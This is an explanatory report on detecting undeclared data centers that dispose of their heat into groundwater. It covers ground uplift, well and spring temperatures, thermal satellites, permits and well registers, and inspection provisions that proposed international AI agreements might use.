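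The best-known injection case is In Salah, a gas field in the Algerian desert. Between 2004 and 2011, its operators injected about 3.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide through three horizontal wells into sandstone 1.9 kilometres down. The ground above the wells rose by about 5 millimetres a year, reaching around 2 centimetres in places. Injection was fairly clearly the cause, because the uplift began after injection started and lay over all three wells. Above one well, the uplift formed two parallel ridges, which models could reproduce only if a steep fracture zone had opened at depth.

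The carbon dioxide occupied perhaps 6 million cubic metres at reservoir pressure, less than a 10 MW one-way system would inject in a year at a temperature rise of 10 degrees. InSAR could therefore plausibly detect one-way injection from systems well below 150 MW, if the rock were as tight and the surface as bare. In the Boulder Zone, InSAR would probably detect no uplift from pressure, because so little pressure builds up.

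### A balanced loop of 3.6 cubic metres a second

A 150 MW loop that returned all its water would disturb distant faults far less than one-way injection. In the good ordinary aquifer used in the earlier pressure estimates, ten years of one-way injection would raise the pressure 20 kilometres away by about 25 bar. With a balanced loop whose injection and extraction fields were 3 kilometres apart, the extraction wells would cancel most of this, and the increase would be less than 2 bar even in the worst direction. That is still above the 0.7 bar in the Oklahoma model. Close to the injection field, the loop would add about 12 bar, so a fault there would be in much the same danger as with one-way injection.

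A regional seismic network in a well-monitored country usually records earthquakes down to about magnitude 2. If a cluster began near a suspected site soon after it opened, investigators would have good reason to request well records. They could not tell from the earthquakes whether the water carried waste heat, since a district heating loop would raise pressure on the fault in the same way. The absence of earthquakes would be even less informative, because most injection wells cause no felt earthquakes and a balanced loop should be less likely to cause them.

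InSAR has a somewhat better chance. The uplift from pressure is roughly:

uplift = C × b × Δp

C is the fraction by which the rock thickens for each bar of extra pressure, about 10⁻⁵ in stiff sandstone and 10⁻⁴ in compact sand. With 12 bar of extra pressure and a thickness of 50 metres, the ground above the injection wells would rise by 6 millimetres over sandstone or 60 millimetres over sand. The ground above the extraction wells would sink by about as much. A bulge beside a hollow is distinctive, but it would form over the first months and then stop changing. In the Boulder Zone, the same loop would add only about 0.2 bar and move the ground by less than a millimetre.

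Heating the rock also raises the ground, more slowly, even when the volumes of water injected and withdrawn are balanced. Rock expands by roughly one part in 100,000 per degree, and somewhat more upward when the surrounding rock keeps it from spreading sideways. Warming 50 metres of rock by 10 degrees would lift the surface by 5 to 8 millimetres. At 150 MW, the raised area would grow by nearly 4 square kilometres a year, and more gently if the formation was deep.

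Movements this small are near the limit of what the method can detect. Farmers who pump groundwater in summer can make the land sink and recover by centimetres each year, and clay swells by similar amounts when wet. An analyst could find a patch of slowly rising ground in a desert or a town, especially with radar images from before the site opened, but would probably miss it under fields or forest. If the patch was visible, its steady growth would help to distinguish heat from pressure, and temperature measurements in a borehole could confirm which was the cause.

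## Evidence from springs, wells and thermal imagery

A thermometer lowered into a well can detect a change of 0.1 degrees. Thermal satellites with global coverage measure only surface temperature, to within about 0.5 to 1 degree. Groundwater warmed by 10 degrees would be obvious in a well that reached it, so the difficulty is having a well in the right place. Cities also warm their groundwater by several degrees without any injection, and this warming can hide a plume or be mistaken for one.

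### Thermometers in wells

In *The evolution of the geothermal potential of a subsurface urban heat island*, Hemmerle, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) collected groundwater temperatures from 266 wells around Cologne, some going back to 1973. To log a well, a technician lowers a temperature meter through the water and takes a reading every 1 to 5 metres. Their meters were accurate to 0.05 to 0.1 degrees, though two instruments could disagree by up to 0.2 degrees. Readings taken during pumping for water-quality samples could be wrong by up to 1 degree, because the water changes temperature on its way up.

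Over a year, the temperature in the Cologne wells varied by 0.5 degrees at 15 metres, but only 0.2 degrees at 20 metres and 0.1 degrees at 30 metres. An unexplained excess of about 0.3 degrees below 30 metres in open countryside would therefore be worth checking. Added heat is harder to detect closer to the surface. Böttcher and Zosseder (2022), in *Thermal influences on groundwater in urban environments*, studied temperature profiles from 752 wells in Munich and found that seasonal changes in shallow aquifers often override the effect of local heat sources.

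A thermometer in a well can detect the heat only after it arrives. In the example gravel, the warm front from a 10 MW site would be about 850 metres downstream after five years. Because the front blurs, a good thermometer might detect its leading edge about 200 metres farther on. A well 2 kilometres downstream would probably show no warming for 15 years or more.

Existing wells are sparse compared with a plume of this size. Tissen, Benz and colleagues (2019), in *Groundwater temperature anomalies in central Europe*, obtained data from 44,205 wells in ten countries, roughly one for every 29 square kilometres. After five years the 10 MW plume would cover about 1.25 square kilometres, so it would have about a 4% chance of containing one of these wells. Only 10,656 of the wells had suitable depths, enough readings across the seasons and enough rural wells nearby for comparison. If only those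 wells are counted, the chance falls to 1%.

A well is more likely to fall within the plume in some cities. *Subsurface urban heat islands in German cities* (Menberg, Bayer and colleagues, 2012) used 1.8 wells per square kilometre in Munich but only about 0.15 in Berlin. At those densities, if the wells are scattered at random and reach the plume, the chance that at least one lies within its outline is about 90% in Munich and 17% in Berlin. The Berlin readings, however, came from a depth of 20 metres, where a plume that began at 50 metres would have caused almost no warming after five years.

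Even a well in the right place may provide little useful temperature data. Only 11% of the wells in Tissen and colleagues' collection had automatic temperature loggers, and staff measured most of the others by hand when they took chemical samples. Bayer, Benz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subsurface warming trends in response to climate change and local heat sources* that monitoring data usually lack either depth or time resolution. A logger records continuously but at only one depth, while full-depth profiles may be taken years apart.

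### The warmth under cities

Menberg and colleagues found that groundwater in the warmest areas of the six German cities they studied was 3 to 7 degrees warmer than in the surrounding countryside. Basel's groundwater is 5 to 7 degrees above its natural temperature and over 18°C in places, according to *Cities*, an article from Eawag, the Swiss institute for water research. The heat has built up over a long time from sources including basements, sealed surfaces, sewers, tunnels and district heating pipes.

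A 10 MW data center would add heat to an aquifer more than twice as fast as the aquifer under Cologne gained it. Hemmerle and colleagues calculated that the Cologne aquifer gained heat at an average rate of 0.027 watts per square metre, or about 4.6 MW over their map of 13 by 13 kilometres. About 66 MW flows into the ground over the same area, but most of it passes into deeper layers or leaves through the Rhine. The extra heat stored in the aquifer under the city centre totalled 936 terajoules, which a 10 MW site produces in three years.

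The data center's heat would be easier to notice because it starts in one place. Near its wells the groundwater would be 10 degrees or more above normal, while groundwater under the centre of Cologne averaged 2.9 degrees warmer than under the outskirts in 2013 to 2020. At the edges of the plume, or where leaked water had mixed with cooler water, an excess of 2 or 3 degrees would be indistinguishable from the normal variation within a city.

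Some ordinary heat sources make groundwater as hot as a data-center plume. Several wells in Frankfurt, 6 to 20 metres deep and downstream of a coal-burning power station, contain water above 30°C. German factories also cool their equipment with groundwater and return it at up to 20°C, the recommended maximum. A data center that warmed the water by 10 degrees would do the same.

Tissen and colleagues tried to explain such hot spots using satellite images. Of the 318 wells in the top 3% for excess temperature, they examined the surroundings of the 45 in built-up areas. They could suggest a heat source for only 16 of these. Five were near underground car parks, where the groundwater was 4.0 to 6.8 degrees above the rural background, and two were near mines, with excesses of 6.2 and 10.6 degrees. Industrial cooling was a likely cause elsewhere, but they could not identify it from satellite images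 and local knowledge.

The heat in 29 of the 45 hottest urban wells had no identified cause, even though the countries had good maps and nobody was trying to hide anything. A verifier who found a warm well in a city would have to rule out many innocent explanations.

The speed of warming helps distinguish injected heat from urban heat, as it did in Winnipeg, where injected water raised temperatures much faster than buildings did. Hemmerle and colleagues found that groundwater under the centre of Cologne warmed by 0.52 degrees per decade, compared with 0.24 on the outskirts. The steepest trend among 64 individual wells was 1.06 degrees per decade. A well near an injection site could warm by about a degree in months.

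Rapid warming alone is weak evidence of an undeclared site. The Cologne well with the steepest warming trend was at 17 to 18°C in 2018 and 2019 and above 20°C in 2020. Hemmerle and colleagues do not attribute that jump to a particular source, but a search for undeclared sites would have made this well a strong candidate for investigation.

A temperature profile can sometimes show whether heat entered a well from above or below. Menberg and colleagues describe a well in Frankfurt whose water was nearly 20°C. Investigators first suspected natural hot water rising from below, which is plausible there because the city lies beside a large fault. But the temperature fell rapidly with depth, so the heat had to come from above. A heated public swimming pool with no insulation under its floor lay upstream of the well.

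### Springs, rivers and coasts

Springs and riverbanks collect groundwater from a wide area, so an investigator can survey more ground there than with wells. In a stream, the densest measurements come from fibre-optic cable. An instrument sends laser pulses down the cable and calculates the temperature at every metre or so from the light scattered back. It commonly resolves differences of about 0.1 degrees over several kilometres. *A multi-scale temperature-based strategy to map hydrologic exchange flows* recommends this method for long automated monitoring, but notes that it measures temperature only at the cable.

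Groundwater that seeps up over a broad area is harder to find than a spring. *Multi-domain thermal imaging for characterizing groundwater upwelling* therefore combines fibre-optic cable, temperature profiles in wells and infrared drone images at a wetland in Denmark. USGS's *Thermal Imaging Cameras for Studying Groundwater/Surface-Water Exchange* describes infrared cameras that can locate warm or cold seeps at scales from centimetres to kilometres.

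Aircraft cover much longer stretches. In good conditions, an airborne infrared camera can distinguish groundwater from surface water when their temperatures differ by little more than 0.1 degrees. Banks, Paylor and Hughes (1996), in *Using thermal-infrared imagery to delineate ground-water discharge*, mapped estuaries whose water averaged 9.3°C. At one site, the water within 40 to 80 metres of the shore was 1 to 2 degrees warmer than the water farther out, and they thought groundwater seeping in could be the cause. *Airborne Thermal Data Identifies Groundwater Discharge at the North-Western Coast* describes a survey of the Dead Sea shore in January 2011, when the groundwater was warmer than the sea. The images showed 72 places where groundwater came out.

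These surveys detected natural groundwater that was only slightly warmer than the water it entered. Warm water from a data center would be at least as easy to detect if it emerged at a spring or along a shore without much mixing. Thermal images show only the water's surface, so they can miss warm water that mixes in before it rises.

The season also affects what infrared images can show. Natural groundwater at 10°C is colder than most rivers in summer and warmer in winter. Groundwater warmed to 20°C may be invisible in July because it matches the river's temperature, but it would be obvious on a January night. An investigator with only summer images could instead look for springs that are warmer than natural groundwater would be.

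Rivers naturally have many warm and cold patches. For USGS's *Comparison of Longitudinal Stream Temperature Profiles and Significant Thermal Features* (2023), an aircraft surveyed three rivers in Washington State in two successive summers. USGS counted 854 thermal features in the first year and 732 in the second. Only 36% to 61% of the features formed by groundwater, side channels and small tributaries persisted from one year to the next. A warm patch that lasts through several winters is therefore a much better reason to suspect waste heat than a new one seen in a single survey.

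The Middle Fork Snoqualmie, one of the three rivers, warmed by about 7 degrees from its upper to its lower end in 2020 and by 9 degrees in 2021. A 10 MW site would warm a river flowing at 10 cubic metres per second by 0.24 degrees. An analyst could detect that increase in such a profile only if it appeared abruptly at one point.

*Thermal mapping of the Columbia River at Hanford* describes infrared images, recorded in three minutes in September 1966, that showed the paths of warm water from nuclear reactors at an American plutonium works. But those reactors released thousands of megawatts straight into the river. If 150 MW reached the Columbia through the ground and mixed fully with a flow of around 3,400 cubic metres a second, it would warm the river by about 0.01°C.

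### What thermal satellites can measure

Landsat 8 and 9 are the most useful public satellites for measuring ground temperature. Their thermal pixels are 100 metres across, resampled to 30 metres in the published images. Each satellite passes over the same place every 16 days, so together they cover it every eight days, but clouds spoil many of the images. ASTER, an older instrument, has 90-metre pixels but takes images less regularly. MODIS covers the Earth daily with pixels a kilometre wide.

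Yellowstone National Park in the United States is a good test of what these instruments can find, because geologists monitor its hot ground closely and can visit it to check. In *Thermal Infrared Remote Sensing At Yellowstone 301*, Condon and Vaughan (2024) use clear winter nights, when the sun's effect is smallest, and subtract the heat radiated by similar ground nearby. Heat from absorbed sunlight can still far exceed the heat from below, even in some geothermal areas.

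Vaughan, Hungerford and Keller (2020), in *A Newly Emerging Thermal Area in Yellowstone*, traced the growth of one patch of hot ground through twenty years of images. The first sign, in July 2000, was a bare spot of less than 225 square metres in a healthy forest. Thermal images showed a hint of extra heat in March 2004 and clear evidence of it in January 2007. Yet nobody noticed the patch until 2018, when the team examined a night image taken by Landsat 8 the year before. By then it covered about 33,300 square metres, or three to four Landsat thermal pixels.

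When the team reached the site in 2019, parts of the ground were 60 to 80°C, with steam vents and boiling temperatures a few centimetres down. Ground at 70°C radiates about 470 watts per square metre more than ground at freezing point. The plume calculated earlier, 10°C warmer than its surroundings and 50 metres down, would eventually deliver half a watt per square metre to the surface, about a thousandth as much.

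Vaughan and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.87 degrees for Landsat 8 and 0.4 degrees for ASTER. The plume would warm the surface by 0.025 to 0.05 degrees, so the signal would have to be at least eight times stronger for even ASTER to detect it. Averaging many images would reduce random errors but not the effects of differences in soil, moisture and vegetation.

The table compares the expected signals of a 10 MW site with the measurement limits and ordinary variation. The first four rows assume a temperature rise of 10 degrees, and the last assumes a rise of 30.

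| Where the heat is measured | Expected warming | Measurement limit | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole inside the plume, 50 m down | Up to 10°C | About 0.1°C | Around 0.1°C in the country, several degrees under a city |
| Spring that draws a quarter of its water from the plume | 2.5°C | About 0.1°C | Small |
| River of 10 m³ per second, fully mixed | 0.24°C | About 0.1°C | Several degrees |
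| Surface above a plume 50 m down, by satellite | 0.025 to 0.05°C | 0.4 to 0.9°C | Many degrees |
| Surface above a plume 5 m down, by satellite | About 1°C | 0.4 to 0.9°C | Many degrees |

Commercial satellites can have much smaller thermal pixels. HotSat-1, which the British company SatVu launched in 2023, had pixels of 3.5 metres but failed after about six months. At that size, an analyst could pick out a warm pond, a heated roof or an exhaust vent that would fill only a small part of a Landsat pixel. A pool of 100 square metres that is 10 degrees warmer than normal raises the average of a Landsat pixel by 0.1 degrees, but it covers about eight of HotSat-1's pixels. Smaller pixels would help much less in detecting the plume itself, because it already fills more than a hundred Landsat pixels but warms them too little to stand out.

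Gaps in snow cover can also reveal warm ground. National Parks Traveler's *Mapping Snow- And Ice-Free Zones To Monitor Thermal Activity In Yellowstone* (2026) describes using sharp colour images to find bare ground in winter, because Landsat and ASTER cannot detect small hot features. The half watt from a plume 50 metres down would melt snow equal to about 0.13 millimetres of water a day, or 13 millimetres over a hundred days of winter, which is far too little to keep the ground clear. The 15 watts from very shallow, very warm groundwater would melt nearly 4 millimetres a day, enough to leave a visible gap in thin snow. Warm seeps could leave similar gaps along a stream.

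Satellite totals can also miss most of the heat, even at Yellowstone. *Use of ASTER and MODIS thermal infrared data to quantify heat flow* estimates that the park radiates at least 2.0 gigawatts of heat, which is 30% to 45% of what geologists calculate from the chemistry of its hot water. The MODIS record also contained several statistically significant changes at one geyser basin, many of which matched no documented event on the ground.

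### Warm buildings and the 2026 dispute

Above ground, buildings also make thermal imagery harder to interpret. In 2026 a paper on the "data heat island effect" reported that land surface temperatures rose by an average of 2 degrees after data centers began operating, with some warming up to 10 kilometres away. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about the environmental effects of AI, argued that the satellites had simply measured new roofs and car parks. On a sunny day, these can be 20 degrees or more hotter than grass. In a MODIS pixel of 500 by 500 metres, 25,000 square metres of such surfaces would raise the average temperature by 2 degrees.

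Masley also calculated that if all the heat from a 100 MW data center warmed only the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive about 12.5 watts. That would still be too little to explain the 1.5 degrees of warming that the paper reported over that distance. In practice most of the heat rises and blows away, and he estimates a warming of 0.02 to 0.05 degrees.

His physical argument seems strong, though he admits he cannot explain why the warming appears suddenly when the data centers open and not during construction. Other surfaces can mislead in the same way. Benz (2017) compared air, ground and groundwater temperatures across Germany and found the greatest human-caused surface warming, 4.5 degrees, at an open-pit lignite mine, more than in Munich or other large cities.

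Even if a data center sent all its heat underground, its roof and car park could make the area look 2 degrees warmer in satellite thermal images, as a warehouse's would. A warm patch over a suspected site is therefore evidence of waste heat only if it persists on winter nights and does not follow the outlines of the buildings.

### The wells, pipes and water levels

Construction is easier to see than heat. Teague and colleagues concluded the same about underwater data centers, where images of ships and shipyards are more useful than thermal images once the site is running. Drilling a well field involves vehicles, roads, changes in terrain and construction, all of which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the things an analyst can recognise at an industrial site in high-resolution images.

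A water-well rig is typically the size of a large lorry and has a mast. If drilling, lining and testing take one to two weeks per well, one rig would need 10 to 20 weeks for the ten wells of a 10 MW site. The 144 wells of a 150 MW site would take one rig about three to six years, or four rigs at least most of a year. Drillers usually pump a new well hard to clean and test it. Pumping at 50 litres a second for a day produces 4,300 cubic metres of water, which must be discharged somewhere.

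After the rigs leave, a wellhead may be no more than a manhole cover or a small shed. The pipe route would stay visible for longer, because burying the pipes would leave a long strip of disturbed soil and crops that analysts can often follow for a season or more. At the ten-year well spacings calculated earlier, the pipes would run for about 1.6 kilometres at 10 MW and 6 kilometres at 150 MW. With water moving at 2 metres a second, a single pipe would be 0.4 metres wide for the smaller site and 1.5 metres for the larger. The pumps also need power cables, although the whole 10 MW site would need only 170 kW for pumping.

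Many innocent projects look similar, since farms, waterworks and builders all hire drilling rigs, and a waterworks also needs large pipes. But a waterworks sends its water to a town, usually through a treatment plant and a reservoir, while a cooling system returns nearly all of its water to a second group of wells. The computer hall would also need its own electricity supply, however its heat was disposed of.

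A pumped system can be detected much sooner from water levels than from temperature. In the example gravel, a 10 MW loop with its two groups of wells 1.6 kilometres apart would raise the water level by about 1.5 metres at a point 500 metres from the injection wells and 1.5 kilometres from the extraction wells. Five kilometres away, in line with the two groups, the change would still be about 40 centimetres. If the aquifer lay under a confining layer, most of the change would appear within days, while the heat would take decades to travel that far.

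More people measure water levels than temperature. In the Cologne area, Hemmerle and colleagues had data from 968 stations for water levels and 266 wells for temperature. Rain, rivers and other pumps move the water level by tens of centimetres or more, so a gradual change would be easy to overlook. A sudden rise in one place, with a matching fall a kilometre or two away and no seasonal recovery, would be harder to explain.

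An unconfined aquifer responds much more slowly because water has to fill or drain the pores, so a change might take years to reach a well 5 kilometres away.

### What an inspector could learn from a borehole

An inspector allowed onto the site could calculate its heat output from the flow and temperature rise of the water at the wells. With a flow meter accurate to 5%, thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees and a temperature rise of 10 degrees, the result would be accurate to about 5%. That is much better than Epoch AI's estimates from counting fans, so an inspection could be useful even if the site looks smaller from above. The inspector would have to be sure that no other pipes or fans carried heat away.

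Outside the fence, the inspector would need boreholes. Accurate water levels in three of them would give the direction of groundwater flow. A line of boreholes across that direction, downstream of the suspected site, could intercept the plume. In the example gravel, a 10 MW plume would be about a kilometre wide after five years, so boreholes 500 metres apart should hit it. They would have to reach the right layer, and temperatures near a new hole take days or weeks to recover from the drilling. Water can also flow up or down inside an open well and distort the temperature profile, as it did at St. Paul.

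The shape of the temperature profile indicates where the heat came from. Under basements, car parks and the Frankfurt swimming pool, the ground is warmest near the top. Where natural hot water rises, the temperature keeps increasing with depth. Injection warms the layer that takes the water, so the temperature peaks at the depth of the well screens and falls off above and below. The inspector can also roughly estimate when injection began from how far the heat has spread into the neighbouring rock.

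An inspector cannot identify the building from the bulge alone. Office air conditioning adds most of its heat in summer, and a seasonal store has a cold zone as well as a warm one. Measurements at the wells over a year could reveal both patterns, but a few tens of metres away the rock averages out day-to-day changes. Water around a landfill or a sewage leak usually contains contaminants such as ammonium. Clean water that differs from its surroundings only in temperature suggests a heat exchanger, but does not show what the exchanger was cooling. A trace of propylene glycol, which is used in server coolant, would suggest a data centre, but ordinary chillers can contain it too.

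A factory that ran all year would be the hardest site to tell apart from a data center. Comparing the heat put into the wells with the site's electricity use would rule out some factories. For a data center, the two figures should nearly match at every hour. A plant that burns gas could put more heat into the ground than it draws in electricity, and one that stores energy in its products, such as an aluminium smelter, would put in less. The figures for an electric furnace could also match, and only a look inside the building would distinguish it from a data center.

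## Permits, well registers and inspections

Inspectors need to know where to measure temperatures and drill. In many countries, anyone who wants to cool a building with groundwater must tell a water authority before pumping starts, and the drilling company files its own report on each well. A verifier could search these records for well fields large enough to cool a data center. But an operator who is breaking a treaty may file nothing or file a false description, so the usefulness of the records depends on how well they are checked.

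### What an American operator files

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates injection wells to protect groundwater that people drink or might one day drink. Many states run the programme on its behalf.

A deep well that disposes of warm water below the lowest usable groundwater would belong to Class I, along with Florida's sewage wells. The operator needs a permit and must first look for old wells within at least 400 metres that could let the water escape. During injection, the operator records pressure, flow and volume continuously, reports to the regulator every three months and tests the well for leaks at least every five years. Federal rules require a continuous temperature record only for hazardous waste, so a verifier could learn from the files on an ordinary Class I well how much water was injected but might have to estimate the heat.

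A doublet that returns cooling water to a shallow aquifer belongs to Class V, which also includes storm drains and large septic systems. Kim (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Water Discharge*, explains that the EPA authorises these wells by rule, so the operator usually needs no individual permit. The operator must still submit an inventory form. The federal minimum for this form covers the facility's name and location, a legal contact, the owner, the type of well and whether the well is in use, but not flow, temperature or megawatts.

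Officials inspect a Class V well perhaps a few times in its life, whereas they visit oil and gas injection wells every year or every few years. They often require no monitoring of cooling water that has passed only through a heat exchanger, because an EPA study assumed that the water changes only in temperature, the property that matters to a verifier.

Kim also reports that no public record identifies individual data centers that inject their cooling water. Some may do so without being identified, because the inventory sorts wells by type and not by what the water has cooled.

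The rules are stricter for rivers. The Clean Water Act defines heat as a pollutant, so a data center that sends warm water directly into a river needs a discharge permit and must report what it releases. Google has such a permit for its site in Douglas County, Georgia, and the site's compliance record is public. Meta's American data centers send their water to sewers and other third parties, so the company does not have to publish discharge reports.

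Extraction wells may be better documented than injection wells. In the Great Lakes basin, anyone who withdraws an average of 100,000 gallons a day or more must register, and a 10 MW site would pump far more than that. Rules elsewhere in the country vary widely.

### Temperature limits in Europe and China

No US federal rule limits how much an operator may warm an aquifer, but several European countries set limits. The table lists the main rules for systems that pump groundwater and return it.

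| Country | Limit on heat | Protection of other users | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Injected water normally up to 25°C, and no lasting surplus of heat | Province assesses interference with neighbouring systems | Provincial permit, yearly reports, public map |
| Switzerland | Groundwater within 3 degrees of its natural temperature, except close to the well | Cantons keep systems away from drinking-water wells | Cantonal permit or licence |
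| Denmark | Returned water up to 25°C, with a monthly average of up to 20°C | Existing supply wells may warm by at most 0.5 degrees | Municipal permit, public well database |
| China | No figure in the national groundwater regulation | Equal volumes out of and back into the same aquifer | Abstraction permit, meters on larger systems |

The Dutch rule on surplus heat would prohibit one-way cooling even if the water were at a permitted temperature. At least once every five years, an operator must have put as much cold into the ground as heat. After five years, a 10 MW data center would have a surplus of 438 gigawatt-hours to remove, so it would need fans or customers for the heat.

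In Switzerland, officials usually apply the 3-degree limit 100 metres downstream of the injection well. The warm front from a 10 MW site in the example gravel would pass that point within months. The operator could comply by warming the water only 3 degrees, but would then need 16 injection wells instead of five. A 150 MW site would need 240 wells to do the same. In Basel, where the city has already warmed the groundwater by more than 3 degrees, a strict reading of the limit would rule out adding any more heat.

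The Danish limit protects individual neighbours. In the simulations for the Perth supercomputer, one nearby well warmed by 6 degrees, 12 times the warming Denmark permits.

Applicants usually have to submit a forecast of the plume showing that they will stay within such limits. A verifier could compare that forecast with the temperature in a single borehole. A reading warmer than forecast would suggest that the operator was injecting more heat than declared.

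China's rules matter because a treaty on AI would have to cover Chinese data centers. Under the groundwater regulation that took effect in December 2021, developers of geothermal projects that pump groundwater must return the same volume to the same aquifer and meter the water in both directions. Developers of projects above a size that each province sets must also send the meter readings live to the water authority. Officials might not count a data center's cooling wells as a geothermal project, but the operator would ordinarily need an abstraction permit anyway.

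A verifier would learn much more from live readings at both sets of wells than from the American inventory form. A 10 MW loop would stand out as a large, steady flow in every season. But the readings go to Chinese officials, and a foreign inspector would need a treaty right to see them.

### How many wells the registers miss

In 1999 the EPA tried to measure the gaps in its records by asking state and regional officials how many Class V wells they had documented and how many they thought existed. Officials had documented about 28,000 return wells from heat pumps and air conditioning and estimated that there were about 33,000, so the records covered roughly 85% of the estimated total. The records covered less than a third of storm drains and about an eighth of large septic systems. Officials had documented about 7,800 cooling-water wells and gave no higher estimate of the total. The list may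 have been complete, or officials may not have looked for undocumented wells.

These figures are old and the estimates were partly guesswork, but they suggest that officials know more about wells that need pumps and a specialist contractor than about simple drains. A data center's wells would be among the better-recorded ones if the operator was honest.

Comparisons of Dutch permits with metered volumes have found that storage systems pump only around half of what their permits allow, since applicants leave themselves a margin. An operator could use that margin to add computers to an existing building without a new application. The yearly reports would show the increase if they were accurate. There are few public figures on how many Dutch operators break the heat rule or misreport, so a shortage of known violations is weak evidence that everyone complies.

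Many wells can escape registration when people have a strong reason to hide them, as in Spain. Around Doñana, a protected wetland in the southwest, farmers pump groundwater for strawberries and other crops. The conservation group WWF has estimated that there are more than 1,000 illegal wells there, and in 2006 it estimated about half a million in the whole country. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain, partly because the authorities had left illegal pumping out of their estimate of groundwater extraction around Doñana.

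Investigators found much of this illegal pumping by comparing satellite and aerial images of irrigated fields and greenhouses with the list of water rights. Inspectors then searched the plots that had no legal supply. A cooling loop does not irrigate crops, so the same images would not reveal it.

The same comparison could use electricity instead of crops. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a constant load of 10 MW does not identify a data center, because smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can look similar in utility records. So can cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. But if a building draws 10 MW day and night and has no large fans, heat customers or registered wells, an investigator has good reason to ask where the heat goes. The method would work only where the utility shares its records and the site uses the grid.

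### Neighbours, courts and drilling companies

People outside the regulator can also reveal an injection site. At Lahaina, on Maui, a county plant injected about 4 million gallons of treated sewage a day into four Class V wells, nearly three-quarters of the flow of a 10 MW cooling loop. Environmental groups believed the sewage was reaching the sea about 800 metres away. University of Hawaii researchers put dye into the wells, and it began to appear at underwater springs after about 12 weeks. Infrared images from an aircraft also showed a patch of unusually warm water there.

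The groups had sued the county in 2012, and in 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that an operator needs a Clean Water Act permit if a discharge through groundwater is the "functional equivalent" of a direct one. Time and distance are usually the most important factors. A data center above fast-draining rock might therefore need a permit for its heat, while one whose plume took decades to reach a river probably would not.

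Officials had known about the Lahaina wells all along, but the evidence of where the water went came from outsiders who worried that sewage would harm a coral reef. Clean, warm water might have attracted much less attention.

Physical damage brings complaints quickly. In 2007 contractors in the German town of Staufen drilled seven boreholes, each 140 metres deep, to heat and cool the town hall. Pressurised groundwater rose along the holes into a layer of anhydrite, a mineral that swells as it turns into gypsum. The ground rose by up to about a centimetre a month, and more than 250 buildings cracked. The damage was caused by displaced groundwater and had little to do with heat.

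Warm groundwater seldom does such visible harm, and people may find it only while looking for something else. Watters and Ferguson, in *Subsurface Thermal Anomalies From Low Temperature Geothermal Systems*, describe a community centre near Halifax, Nova Scotia, with 12 closed-loop boreholes about 152 metres deep. The system leaked several hundred litres of propylene glycol soon after it started. Investigators put three monitoring wells downstream to trace the leak, and measurements in April 2009 also showed the temperature changing.

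The change was greatest at the bottom of each well, so it probably came from the boreholes rather than the weather. Conduction could not have carried the heat so far in the time available, so groundwater was moving it. There were wells in the right place only because of the leak. Watters and Ferguson add that the regulations did not necessarily give officials a way to assess heat that crossed a property boundary.

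A neighbour with a groundwater cooling system would have more reason to notice warmer water, as owners in Winnipeg did. Water utilities test their wells regularly, though mostly for chemicals and microbes. Someone with an ordinary garden well may never measure its temperature.

Residents near some American data centers have complained that their private wells now produce sediment that clogs their pipes. The companies deny responsibility, and Kim concludes that there is too little public information to establish the cause. An investigator could test the wells in response to such a complaint, but the complaint is not evidence that anyone is injecting heat.

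Drilling companies must often report their work even if the well's owner doesn't want them to. Texas, for example, requires the driller to file a report within 60 days of completing a well. Such reports typically give the location, depth and rock layers, which a verifier could use to decide where to measure. But the reports may not be public. California collected drillers' reports for decades but kept them confidential until 2015.

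### When the state keeps the register

A company that hides a data center from its own government has to deceive several groups that keep separate records. The water authority has permits, the driller has well reports and the electricity company has meter readings. Officials can compare these records and inspect the site. The company could bribe or mislead some of these people, but each additional person involved increases the chance that someone will reveal the data center.

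Officials sometimes withhold data-center records from the public. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret, although it later released the figures. A national government breaking a treaty could go much further by leaving the wells out of the register, classifying the drilling reports or describing the system as district heating. Foreign inspectors would then learn nothing from the register unless they could check its accuracy.

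Inspectors can test a well register by searching for wells independently, in images or on the ground, and checking whether the register lists them. If they pick 60 at random from all the wells they found and all 60 are listed, they can be 95% confident that the register contains at least 95% of the wells such a search can find. If it contained a smaller share, all 60 would be listed less than one time in 20.

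This would be good evidence of ordinary record-keeping but would do little to rule out deliberate concealment. In a country with a million wells, a register that was 99.9% complete would still omit 1,000 wells, enough for a hundred 10 MW sites with ten wells each. A state would also choose carefully which wells to leave out. Inspectors could check old copies of the register for entries that had since disappeared.

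Raw readings from monitoring wells would be harder to falsify than a list of permits. Water levels at neighbouring wells have to be consistent with one another and with the rainfall, so a forger would have to alter many records in a physically plausible way. China's national network has about 20,000 automatic stations that record groundwater levels and temperatures, or one for every 470 square kilometres. A 10 MW loop can change the water level by tens of centimetres within 5 kilometres of its site. If the stations were spread evenly, there would be about a one-in-six chance of a station within that distance, but only about a 0.3% chance of one inside the heat plume after five years.

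Some neighbouring countries already share such data. Swiss and French authorities jointly manage the aquifer beneath Geneva and the adjoining part of France, and users on both sides meter what they pump. A treaty on AI could copy this arrangement, but rival powers would probably object to handing over detailed maps of their water supply.

Existing treaty proposals do not require any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals. Six of the proposals include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site another party suspects, and five include whistleblower protection. None of the categories covers wells, drilling reports or groundwater data. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which would include each country's supervision of its own wells.

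Some of the proposed measures could be extended to wells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a central register of AI chips and perhaps also of data centers that draw more than about 1 MW, including those without AI chips. If the data-center entries also stated how each site got rid of its heat, inspectors could compare them with the water authority's records. Scher and Thiergart also propose checking a declared site's power use against the number of chips it reports. The heat going down its wells would be a second check on that number.

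In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a plant's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. This would help at declared sites. They rate inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplementary measure, because inspectors first need other information to identify a suspicious building. A group of large wells with no convincing purpose could provide that information.

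The inspectors would then need permission to enter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, though no country has ever used this power.

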